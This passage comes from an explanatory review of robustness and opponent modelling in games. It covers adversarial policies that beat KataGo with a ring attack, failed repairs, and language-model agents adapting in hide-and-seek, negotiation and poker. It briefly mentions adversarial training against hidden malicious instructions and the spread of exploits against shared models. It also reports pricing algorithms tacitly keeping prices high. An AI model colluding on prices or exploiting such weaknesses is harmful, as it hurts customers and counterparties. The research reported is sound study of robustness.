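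The choice of opponents also favoured the exploiter. An equilibrium player mixes only between actions that earn the same against another equilibrium player. A player who changes only the mixture therefore loses almost nothing to an equilibrium opponent, and the equilibrium strategy averaged about 0 in these matches. It would also have earned something against opponents who make ordinary mistakes, such as folding a certain winner.

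Caen and colleagues say StratFormer maintains near-equilibrium safety because it did only 0.05 worse than the equilibrium strategy when each played against an equilibrium opponent. But this does not measure exploitability, because a best response might win much more from StratFormer than the equilibrium opponent did. Training in separate phases did help against the equilibrium opponent. A version that learned best responses from the start gained nearly as much overall (0.102) but did twice as badly against that opponent.

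Earlier designs included an explicit way to return to safe play. Haobo Fu and colleagues published one in 2022, GSCU ("greedy when sure and conservative when uncertain"). It estimates the opponent's strategy and computes a response with a network trained on a population. A bandit algorithm then chooses between that response and a fixed conservative strategy, based on the rewards each has earned.

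StratFormer has no such switch. Its caution comes entirely from training, so it can do worse than equilibrium play if it fails to recognise from the record that it should be cautious against an opponent. Against the medium-strength over-caller, for example, it finished about 500 big blinds behind the equilibrium strategy over 3,000 hands, apparently because it kept bluffing a player who rarely folds. An agent that tracked its own results could have noticed and gone back to equilibrium play.

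### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Go, a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, provides the clearest evidence that strong play does not guarantee robustness. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by self-play and, at its usual settings, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat it. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. To plan ahead, it could also query KataGo's network for the move KataGo would play in any position.

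The attacker was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a version that examined about 4,000 positions per move. It still won 72% when KataGo examined 10 million. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

The attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't detect the threat until it is too late to save the ring. Human experts can learn this attack and use it to beat several top programs without help from a computer.

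An exact equilibrium strategy would not have this weakness, but KataGo learned mostly from positions in games between two copies of itself, and nothing in that training encouraged either copy to play like the attacker.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For the first, KataGo's developer had already changed the training so that a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, started from positions with dangerous rings. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns learning to beat each other. For the third, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network caused the weakness.

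All three failed against newly trained attackers:

| Repair | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, December 2023 | Offering two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by the last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, by a new attacker | 512 | 81% |
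| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack in the first row, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give up two stones for no reason, then relies on a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing.

The repairs did make attacks harder. The new attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions, and Tseng and colleagues could not raise that rate much with further training. In the nine rounds, finding new attacks also took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them. But KataGo had to learn a defence to each successive ring attack, even though the attacks look almost the same to a human and are equally easy for a human to stop.

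The vision transformer had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. They suggest training against many more attacks, using a population method such as PSRO, or updating the program while opponents are still looking for weaknesses. Training against attacks has had more success with language models. In *GPT-Red* (2026), models that trained against a learning attacker became steadily better at resisting hidden malicious instructions in tests they had not trained on. But one way of training the attacker made it more likely to settle on a narrow class of attacks.

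The problem in Go appears to persist. In August 2026, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a claim by Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, that a person can beat the top programs by pretending to be hopeless at Go and playing chaotic moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. His account is not a controlled test, but it matches what the attackers did. KataGo's official training had moved to transformer networks by September 2026, but the results for the vision transformer suggest that this change alone will not fix the weakness.

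People can also beat KataGo with ordinary play, but even a top player needs a head start. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a match against it 2–1 in July 2026, according to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds a move, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains. In the second game, he kept the position simple to protect his lead. The attackers, by contrast, beat KataGo without a head start, despite playing badly.

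### When varied training misses real opponents

Even a large training population can leave out whole kinds of play. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors agent trains against 1,000 opponents, each of whom mixes rock and paper in different proportions and never plays scissors. The agent's best response is paper if the opponent plays rock more than a third of the time, and scissors otherwise. It learns to estimate how often the opponent plays rock and to choose between paper and scissors, but it never has a reason to play rock.

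This agent will do well against new opponents who also mix rock and paper. But if it meets someone who plays rock 40% of the time and scissors 60%, it will choose paper and lose an average of 0.2 a round, when rock would have won 0.6. Training it against another 1,000 opponents who mix rock and paper would not fix this.

Researchers try to avoid such gaps by rewarding new members of a population for being different, either in the situations they reach or in their payoffs against the other members. Bighashdel and colleagues report that some measures of difference don't track how close the population is to an equilibrium. A better measure is the exploitability of the best mixture the population can form. In the example, this exploitability stays at 1/3 no matter how many mixtures of rock and paper the designer adds, and drops to 0 when the designer adds scissors.

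Some methods train a single network to respond to random mixtures of all the strategies in the population. The network then does nearly as well as possible against any such mixture. This may prepare it for far more opponents than the population contains, but not for a strategy that no mixture can reproduce.

The results of a held-out test depend on how the held-out opponents differ from the training ones. The same procedure produced StratFormer's training opponents and the 12 unseen opponents it was tested on, so the test shows only that StratFormer can handle new opponents of a familiar kind. In the rock-paper-scissors benchmark, where different people wrote the programs, agents did much worse against programs they had not trained against.

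A designer can make the test harder by leaving every opponent of one type out of training, for example by training StratFormer without any maniacs and then testing it against them. An even harder test is to train a new attacker. After nine rounds of training, the repaired KataGo could beat all eight earlier attackers in the series, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that went into the repaired program, beat it in four games out of five. Testing against only the earlier attackers would have suggested that the repair had worked.

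## How well do language-model agents adapt to unknown counterparties?

A language-model agent enters a game without a solved strategy. Its parameters stay fixed during a match, so it has to work out how the other side behaves from the rules and the record of play, which it receives as text. It can also send messages, so people use such agents to bargain as well as to compete. In bargaining, the other agent is a *counterparty*, whose interests partly agree with the agent's own because both sides gain from a deal but disagree about the terms.

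An agent with a record of past interactions does not necessarily learn from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two Gemini 2.5 Flash agents negotiate a price 20 times in a row with the full history available. They tried 49 combinations of prompts, and in most of them the average payoff hardly changed between the first five negotiations and the last five.

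### Hide-and-seek against opponents that learn

An agent can earn more without understanding its opponent any better, so in *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) separately measured the agent's payoff, its prediction of the opponent's next move, and its estimate of what the opponent believes. Their game is matching pennies, played by a seeker and a hider. The seeker wins 1 point if the two players' actions match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider gets the opposite. A player who tosses a coin averages 0 against any opponent. Each main test ran for 20 matches of 50 rounds, and the language model received only the rules and the record of play.

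The most important opponents were three programs that reason to different depths. ToM0 ("ToM" is short for "theory of mind") estimates how often the other player chooses each action. ToM1 assumes that the other player is learning this way and works out what they will expect. ToM2 reasons one level deeper. Because these are programs, the researchers knew the exact probability of each program's next action and what it believed about the language model. Other opponents followed simpler rules, such as *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats an action after a win and changes it after a loss.

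The table shows average scores per match against ToM2 for several sizes of the open model Qwen2.5. The number before "B" is the parameter count in billions.

| Player | As seeker | As hider |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −4.9 | −11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −13.5 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −13.0 | −16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B after training | +2.3 | −1.2 |

A score of −13 means winning about 37% of the rounds. None of the untrained models did as well as flipping a coin, and the largest did worse than the smallest. More reasoning did not reliably help either. Another open model, GPT-OSS-20B, won 48.4% of rounds as the hider at low reasoning effort, 47.0% at medium and 47.7% at high.

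The same models could do well against a simple pattern: Qwen2.5 72B scored 48 out of 50 against win-stay, lose-shift in one of its roles. But success depended on the set-up. When Qwen2.5 32B was prompted to write down a prediction and a best reply before acting, its score against win-stay, lose-shift fell by 27 points as seeker and 32 as hider. The same format raised GPT-5.4's score against ToM2 by 9 points as hider and made no clear difference as seeker. Some of the Qwen runs also differed in their prompts and software, so the format may not explain the whole drop.

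Two trained models learned to beat particular opponents. The first, shown in the last row of the table, was one that the researchers trained on good replies from recorded matches. It learned to compete with ToM2, but against GPT-5.4 it earned +1.9 as seeker and −14.7 as hider. The second, trained with reinforcement learning, scored more than 33 in both roles against win-stay, lose-shift, but about 1 or less against ToM2, and −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4.

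### Using a belief and inferring it

To choose the right reply in this game, an agent only needs to know which action the opponent is more likely to take. If the opponent chooses the left box 55% of the time, a forecast of 95% still leads to the right reply, even though it is off by 40 percentage points. Payoffs can therefore improve while forecasts stay poor. Xie and colleagues tested forecasts separately, on recorded matches.

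Qwen2.5 7B, trained to predict the opponent's action probabilities, had a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 11 percentage points when the prompt named the opponent's type and settings. When the model had to infer these from the history, the error was about 23 points, nearly as bad as always answering 50%. Leaving the type and settings out of half the training examples reduced the error from 22 points to 18, though forecasts for ToM0 got worse.

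GPT-5.4 also had difficulty predicting an opponent whose rules it didn't know. When researchers gave it the opponent's exact rules, it calculated the probabilities correctly to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its forecasts were typically off by about 24 percentage points. A small predictor trained for this task was off by 14 using the same observations, so the history contained useful evidence. GPT-5.4's reports of what the opponent believed were less accurate than always answering 50%.

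The researchers then replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of the opponent's belief with the correct one, and the model chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36. Beliefs taken from unrelated matches did not have this effect, so GPT-5.4 was using the content of the belief.

A correct belief provides much of the answer, however. If a hider expects the seeker to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, and a seeker who knows this needs only one more step. The experiment shows that GPT-5.4 could take that step but had trouble forming the belief from the history. The 54 decisions came from only six recorded matches, though.

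### A proof of convergence

Kang reaches a more hopeful conclusion for a different class of games. In the proof, agents use Thompson's response in a repeated game. As in the poker experiments by Southey and colleagues, the agent draws one possible opponent strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to it, here over the rest of the game. Kang argues that this method describes language models better than exact maximization does, because a model's output is a random draw.

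Responding to a single draw costs something when the agent is unsure. Kang shows that, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, the cost is at most

*D* = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²,

where *p*ₖ is the probability the agent gives to strategy *k*. *D* is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With beliefs of 90% and 10%, it is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18. With 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02. As the agent becomes certain, the randomness stops mattering, and the classical results on Bayesian learning apply. From some point on, the players' behaviour stays close to an equilibrium of the repeated game.

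The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Each agent considers a finite list of strategies, and the opponent's true strategy is on it.
- The evidence eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for different play.
- The agent carries out the plan it has chosen.
- The game is not one in which predictability hurts every player, which excludes rock-paper-scissors.

The last condition also excludes hide-and-seek, because anyone who commits to an action in that game loses every round. The proof is therefore consistent with the results of Xie and colleagues. But the experiments cast doubt on the second assumption, because the language models were bad at inferring the opponent's strategy from the history. This inference can fail even for a perfect reasoner, since an agent that always cooperates cannot recognise tit-for-tat.

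Kang also analyses a simpler agent that predicts only the other player's next move and replies to it. If every player does this and their predictions become accurate, play settles on an equilibrium of the one-round game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players then defect, as no-regret learners do, because each ignores how the other will react later.

The experiments used two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a contest between two firms over when to run promotions. Each match lasted at least 200 rounds, and each condition had 20 matches. The model picked the opponent's strategy from a list, and the program then simulated several replies and played the best one. Kang reports that the results agreed with the theory. Using a short list that was the same for both copies helped. If the agents came from different designers, their lists would not be guaranteed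 to include each other's strategies.

Convergence also doesn't measure how the outcome affects people outside the game. Kang cites studies in which pricing algorithms kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. Such prices can be an equilibrium for the firms, but the customers who pay them are not players.

### Simulating the other side of a negotiation

One way to help an agent adapt is to make it rehearse. The method of Liu and colleagues works as follows each time the agent has to speak:

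1. Propose five different strategies and write a message for each.
2. Give the record of earlier negotiations to a second language model, which summarises the counterparty's habits and then plays its part.
3. Simulate the rest of the negotiation once for each message, and send the message that led to the best result.

This is a form of fictitious play because the second model imitates the counterparty's average past behaviour. In theory, imitation errors add up over the negotiation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the imitation is off by at most 0.05 at each of the counterparty's five turns, the simulated payoff of any strategy is off by at most 0.25.

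The second model is prompted to assume a response that favours the agent when the counterparty's response is uncertain. Data-biased responses in poker are instead designed for the worst case wherever the agent has no data. Optimism makes more sense in negotiation because the agent learns by testing ambitious offers, and the counterparty also loses if there is no deal. But a rejection ends the negotiation, so a mistaken offer can leave the agent with nothing from that round.

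The researchers tested the method on two games. In the first, a seller with a cost of 43 faced a buyer with a budget of 63, and neither knew the other's limit. A price of 50 would earn the seller 7 and the buyer 13. In the second, each agent held 25 units of a resource worth 0.5 to it and 5 units of one worth 2.5, while the other agent's holdings and values were reversed. If each agent gave the other its 25 lower-value units, both would gain 50.

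The counterparty was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also had the full history. The table shows how much three methods improved on ordinary prompting in the price negotiation, in the paper's reward units. The margins of error are about 1 to 3.

| Model and role | Longer reasoning | Rating five messages | Simulating five messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | +2.0 | +0.7 | +3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, seller | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.8 |
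| Qwen3, buyer | −0.4 | +4.1 | +10.0 |
| Qwen3, seller | +11.2 | +18.1 | +18.5 |
| Llama 3.3, buyer | – | −1.8 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.3, seller | – | +10.6 | +14.7 |

Across both games, simulation had the highest average in 11 of 12 comparisons, but the source of the gain varied. When Qwen3 was the seller, writing five messages and having a model rate them achieved nearly all of the gain without simulating the counterparty. Simulation helped much more when Qwen3 was the buyer. Asking Qwen3 to imagine the whole procedure within a single answer gained only 2.6, so a separate model of the counterparty helped in that role.

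Liu and colleagues also prove that no fixed strategy is best against every counterparty in these games. A counterparty might, for example, agree to a generous deal only after receiving one particular message. They tested seven personas, including "cunning", "desperate" and "fully rational", and none did best against all the others.

The resource exchange shows that adaptation need not come at the counterparty's expense. The two agents' combined gains were highest when both used simulation.

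### Causal models of an opponent

*SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explicitly models the opponent as a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from what the opponent sees to what it does. After each of the opponent's actions, a language model writes an explanation of it, and a second step turns the explanation into a chain of factors. In a game where players try to guess 80% of the average number, the chain might run from last round's average to the average the opponent expects to the number it picks. The program merges factors with the same meaning and keeps the most frequent ones. To predict the next action, it works through the graph one factor at a time, using examples of earlier correct predictions about the same opponent.

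All agents ran on GPT-4o and played five practice games before the test. The baselines received the records of these games as text. The causal method won 53% of the guessing games, averaged over seven kinds of opponent. The next-best method, which reasons explicitly about what others think, won 45%, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning won 35%. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, the causal method survived an average of 7.8 rounds, compared with 7.1 for the second-best method.

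Adding a simple graph with arrows straight from observations to actions reduced the average prediction error from 43% to 30% and raised the win rate from 4% to 19%. Then adding the intermediate factors reduced the error only to 27% but, surprisingly, raised the win rate to 51%. Payoff and accuracy also did not change together in the hide-and-seek results.

The graph stayed fixed after the practice games, so the experiment measured how well the agents used what they had already seen. It did not test whether they could adapt when an opponent changed. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph's arrows describe patterns in behaviour and may not reflect the opponent's real reasons.

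### Fictitious play in writing

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, prepare the agent's strategy before play begins. A language model writes a strategy in words for every player. In each of four rounds, it summarises each player's past strategies and writes a new best response to the summaries of the others. Each player's final strategy is a summary of all the strategies written for that player. The agent follows this text without revising it during play, so the method is closer to computing an equilibrium than to modelling an opponent.

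The tests covered 13 games, including Kuhn poker, Liar's Dice, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and four kinds of bargaining. *Tournament strength* is a method's average payoff against the other methods. *Robustness* is a frozen strategy's lowest payoff over ten rounds in which a language model rewrites the opponents' strategies to beat it. The model Qwen3.5-35B carried out every strategy.

| How the strategy was written | Tournament strength | Robustness |
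|---|---|---|
| One attempt, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.496 | 0.359 |
| One attempt, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.500 | 0.355 |
| Debate between agents | 0.496 | 0.363 |
| Reasoning about others' thoughts | 0.527 | 0.369 |
| Response to latest strategy only | 0.491 | 0.374 |
| Written fictitious play | 0.533 | 0.421 |

The method is only slightly stronger in tournaments than reasoning about others' thoughts. Its gain in robustness is larger, as one would expect, because it prepares for a whole history of opponents. In the two single attempts, a model about a twentieth of the size wrote strategies that were just as good.

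Results differ widely between games, which the averages don't show. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, responding only to the latest strategy scored 0.899 in the tournament, while written fictitious play scored 0.500. The simpler method quickly settled on defection, which no opponent can exploit. In the four bargaining games, written fictitious play averaged 0.508 in the tournament and 0.496 for robustness. Reasoning about others' thoughts had a higher tournament average (0.521), and debate was slightly more robust (0.502), so written fictitious play had no clear advantage in bargaining.

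### Testing a change before adopting it

When several agents revise their strategies at once, an agent can't easily tell whether its own change helped. Its payoff may have risen because another agent made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues' agents avoid this problem by testing their old and new rules against the same saved opponents, with the same random events, in 64 simulated games. An agent adopts the new rules only if they earn at least 0.005 more on average. Using the same events halved the variance of the comparison.

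One of their tests was an auction in which four bidders each privately learn what an item is worth to them, and the highest bidder pays their own bid. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the equilibrium is to bid three quarters of one's value, so a bidder with a value of 0.8 should bid 0.6. Against three equilibrium bidders, that bid wins with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and earns about 0.10 on average. Bidding 0.72 raises the probability of winning to about 0.88 but lowers average earnings to about 0.07, because each win brings less profit.

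Four agents based on Qwen3.5-397B bid in these auctions for 15 rounds of revision. The baseline revised its rules from experience without testing the changes. By the end, its average distance from the equilibrium was 0.133, compared with 0.057 for the agents that tested their changes. The testing agents' starting rules were already fairly close to the equilibrium, so these agents mostly avoided getting worse. In a market game where firms choose how much to produce, the testing agents' distance fell from 0.109 to 0.065, while the baseline reached 0.077.

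The baseline adopted about four revisions per round across the four agents, while the testing agents adopted fewer than one. Zhang and colleagues did not run a version without the acceptance threshold, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of testing from that of revising less often. Distance from equilibrium is also an indirect measure of adaptation, because an agent should move away from the equilibrium against bidders who always bid too low.

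### Poker tournaments between models

Games between different language models show how well each model does against opponents that weren't selected for it. *Poker Arena* (2026) had seven models play together in 50 tournaments of 20 hands each. Each model started every tournament with 1,000 chips and no memory of earlier ones. The standard errors in this table are calculated from the published variation between tournaments.

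| Model | Total chips won | Average per tournament | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +15,730 | +315 | 101 |
| Grok 4 | +3,705 | +74 | 64 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −937 | −19 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | −1,060 | −21 | 71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2,095 | −42 | 53 |
| Qwen3-max | −2,785 | −56 | 56 |
| Kimi K2 | −12,558 | −251 | 59 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was clearly ahead and Kimi K2 clearly behind, but the results do not show a clear order among the five models in between. Twenty hands leave almost no time to learn about six opponents, so the winner probably won by playing better poker from the start.

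*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of adaptation, designed for Kaggle, a platform for AI competitions. Ten models played two-player no-limit hold'em in pairs, with 20,000 hands for each pair and 900,000 in total. Each episode had 100 hands, and a model could read the full record of its current episode. The models played each sequence of deals twice, swapping seats the second time, which cancels some of the luck. The models were prompted to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent.

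Both players saw each other's cards after every hand, even if someone had folded. This removes the main difficulty of learning in poker and makes adaptation easier than it would be at a real table. A model's total winnings reflect both general skill and adaptation. Comparing early and late hands in the episodes would help separate the two, as would testing the models without the record.

Language models have also played against programs with computed strategies. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) tested models up to GPT-4o and o4-mini in Leduc and limit Texas hold'em, and CFR+ beat all of them. The larger models could exploit some opponents whose strategies were further from equilibrium. Each pairing played only 100 games, and developers have since released much stronger models than any in these three studies.

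### When counterparties run the same model

An agent deployed today may meet many counterparties that run the same language model, possibly its own. What it learns about one of them is then more likely to apply to the others, though their strategies may still differ because the prompt, the role and the history all affect how a model plays. If twenty counterparties do share a strategy, ten rounds with each provide 200 rounds of evidence about it.

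Other agents can use that evidence too. Cao and colleagues saved the causal model that GPT-4o had built of a particular GPT-4o opponent and gave it to two weaker models. Without further training, Llama 3 8B's win rate against that opponent rose from 7% to 31%, and a Mixtral model's rose from 2% to 27%. Knowledge of a weakness in a widely used model could spread in the same way, allowing many parties to exploit what one of them found.

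A counterparty can also practise in private against its own copy of the model. Shen and colleagues ran a similar robustness test, although their attacker practised against a fixed written strategy. The attacker played four matches before each revision and did its greatest damage to most methods within the first four rounds, or about 16 matches.

An agent that expects such practice can randomise in games like hide-and-seek, although language models may need special prompting to do this well. In bargaining, a predictable agent may do better, for instance if counterparties know it will reject a bad offer.

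Testing an agent against copies of itself can also give misleading results. An agent that uses its own model to simulate a counterparty may predict it unusually well if the counterparty runs the same model. Liu and colleagues therefore used a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for the simulation when both sides of a negotiation ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Good results among copies also may not carry over to strangers. In Diplomacy, for example, DORA failed among players who followed human conventions.

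A method's advantage can disappear once everyone adopts it. In the water auction, an agent using the causal method of Cao and colleagues survived between 7.4 and 9.1 rounds against other methods, but only 4.9 against copies of itself. An agent that reasoned about what others think survived 6.1 rounds against those copies, so a designer whose opponents all used the causal method would have done better to choose that agent.

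Finally, copies of a model may coordinate without intending to. In the majority vote from earlier, the third player lost ½ a point a round when the other two secretly shared a coin. Two players that run the same model, with the same prompt and settings that remove all randomness, would always make the same choice because they read the same public record. A third player who cannot predict that choice would again lose ½ a point a round. But if the third player has access to the model, it can work out their choice and match it, and everyone gets 0.
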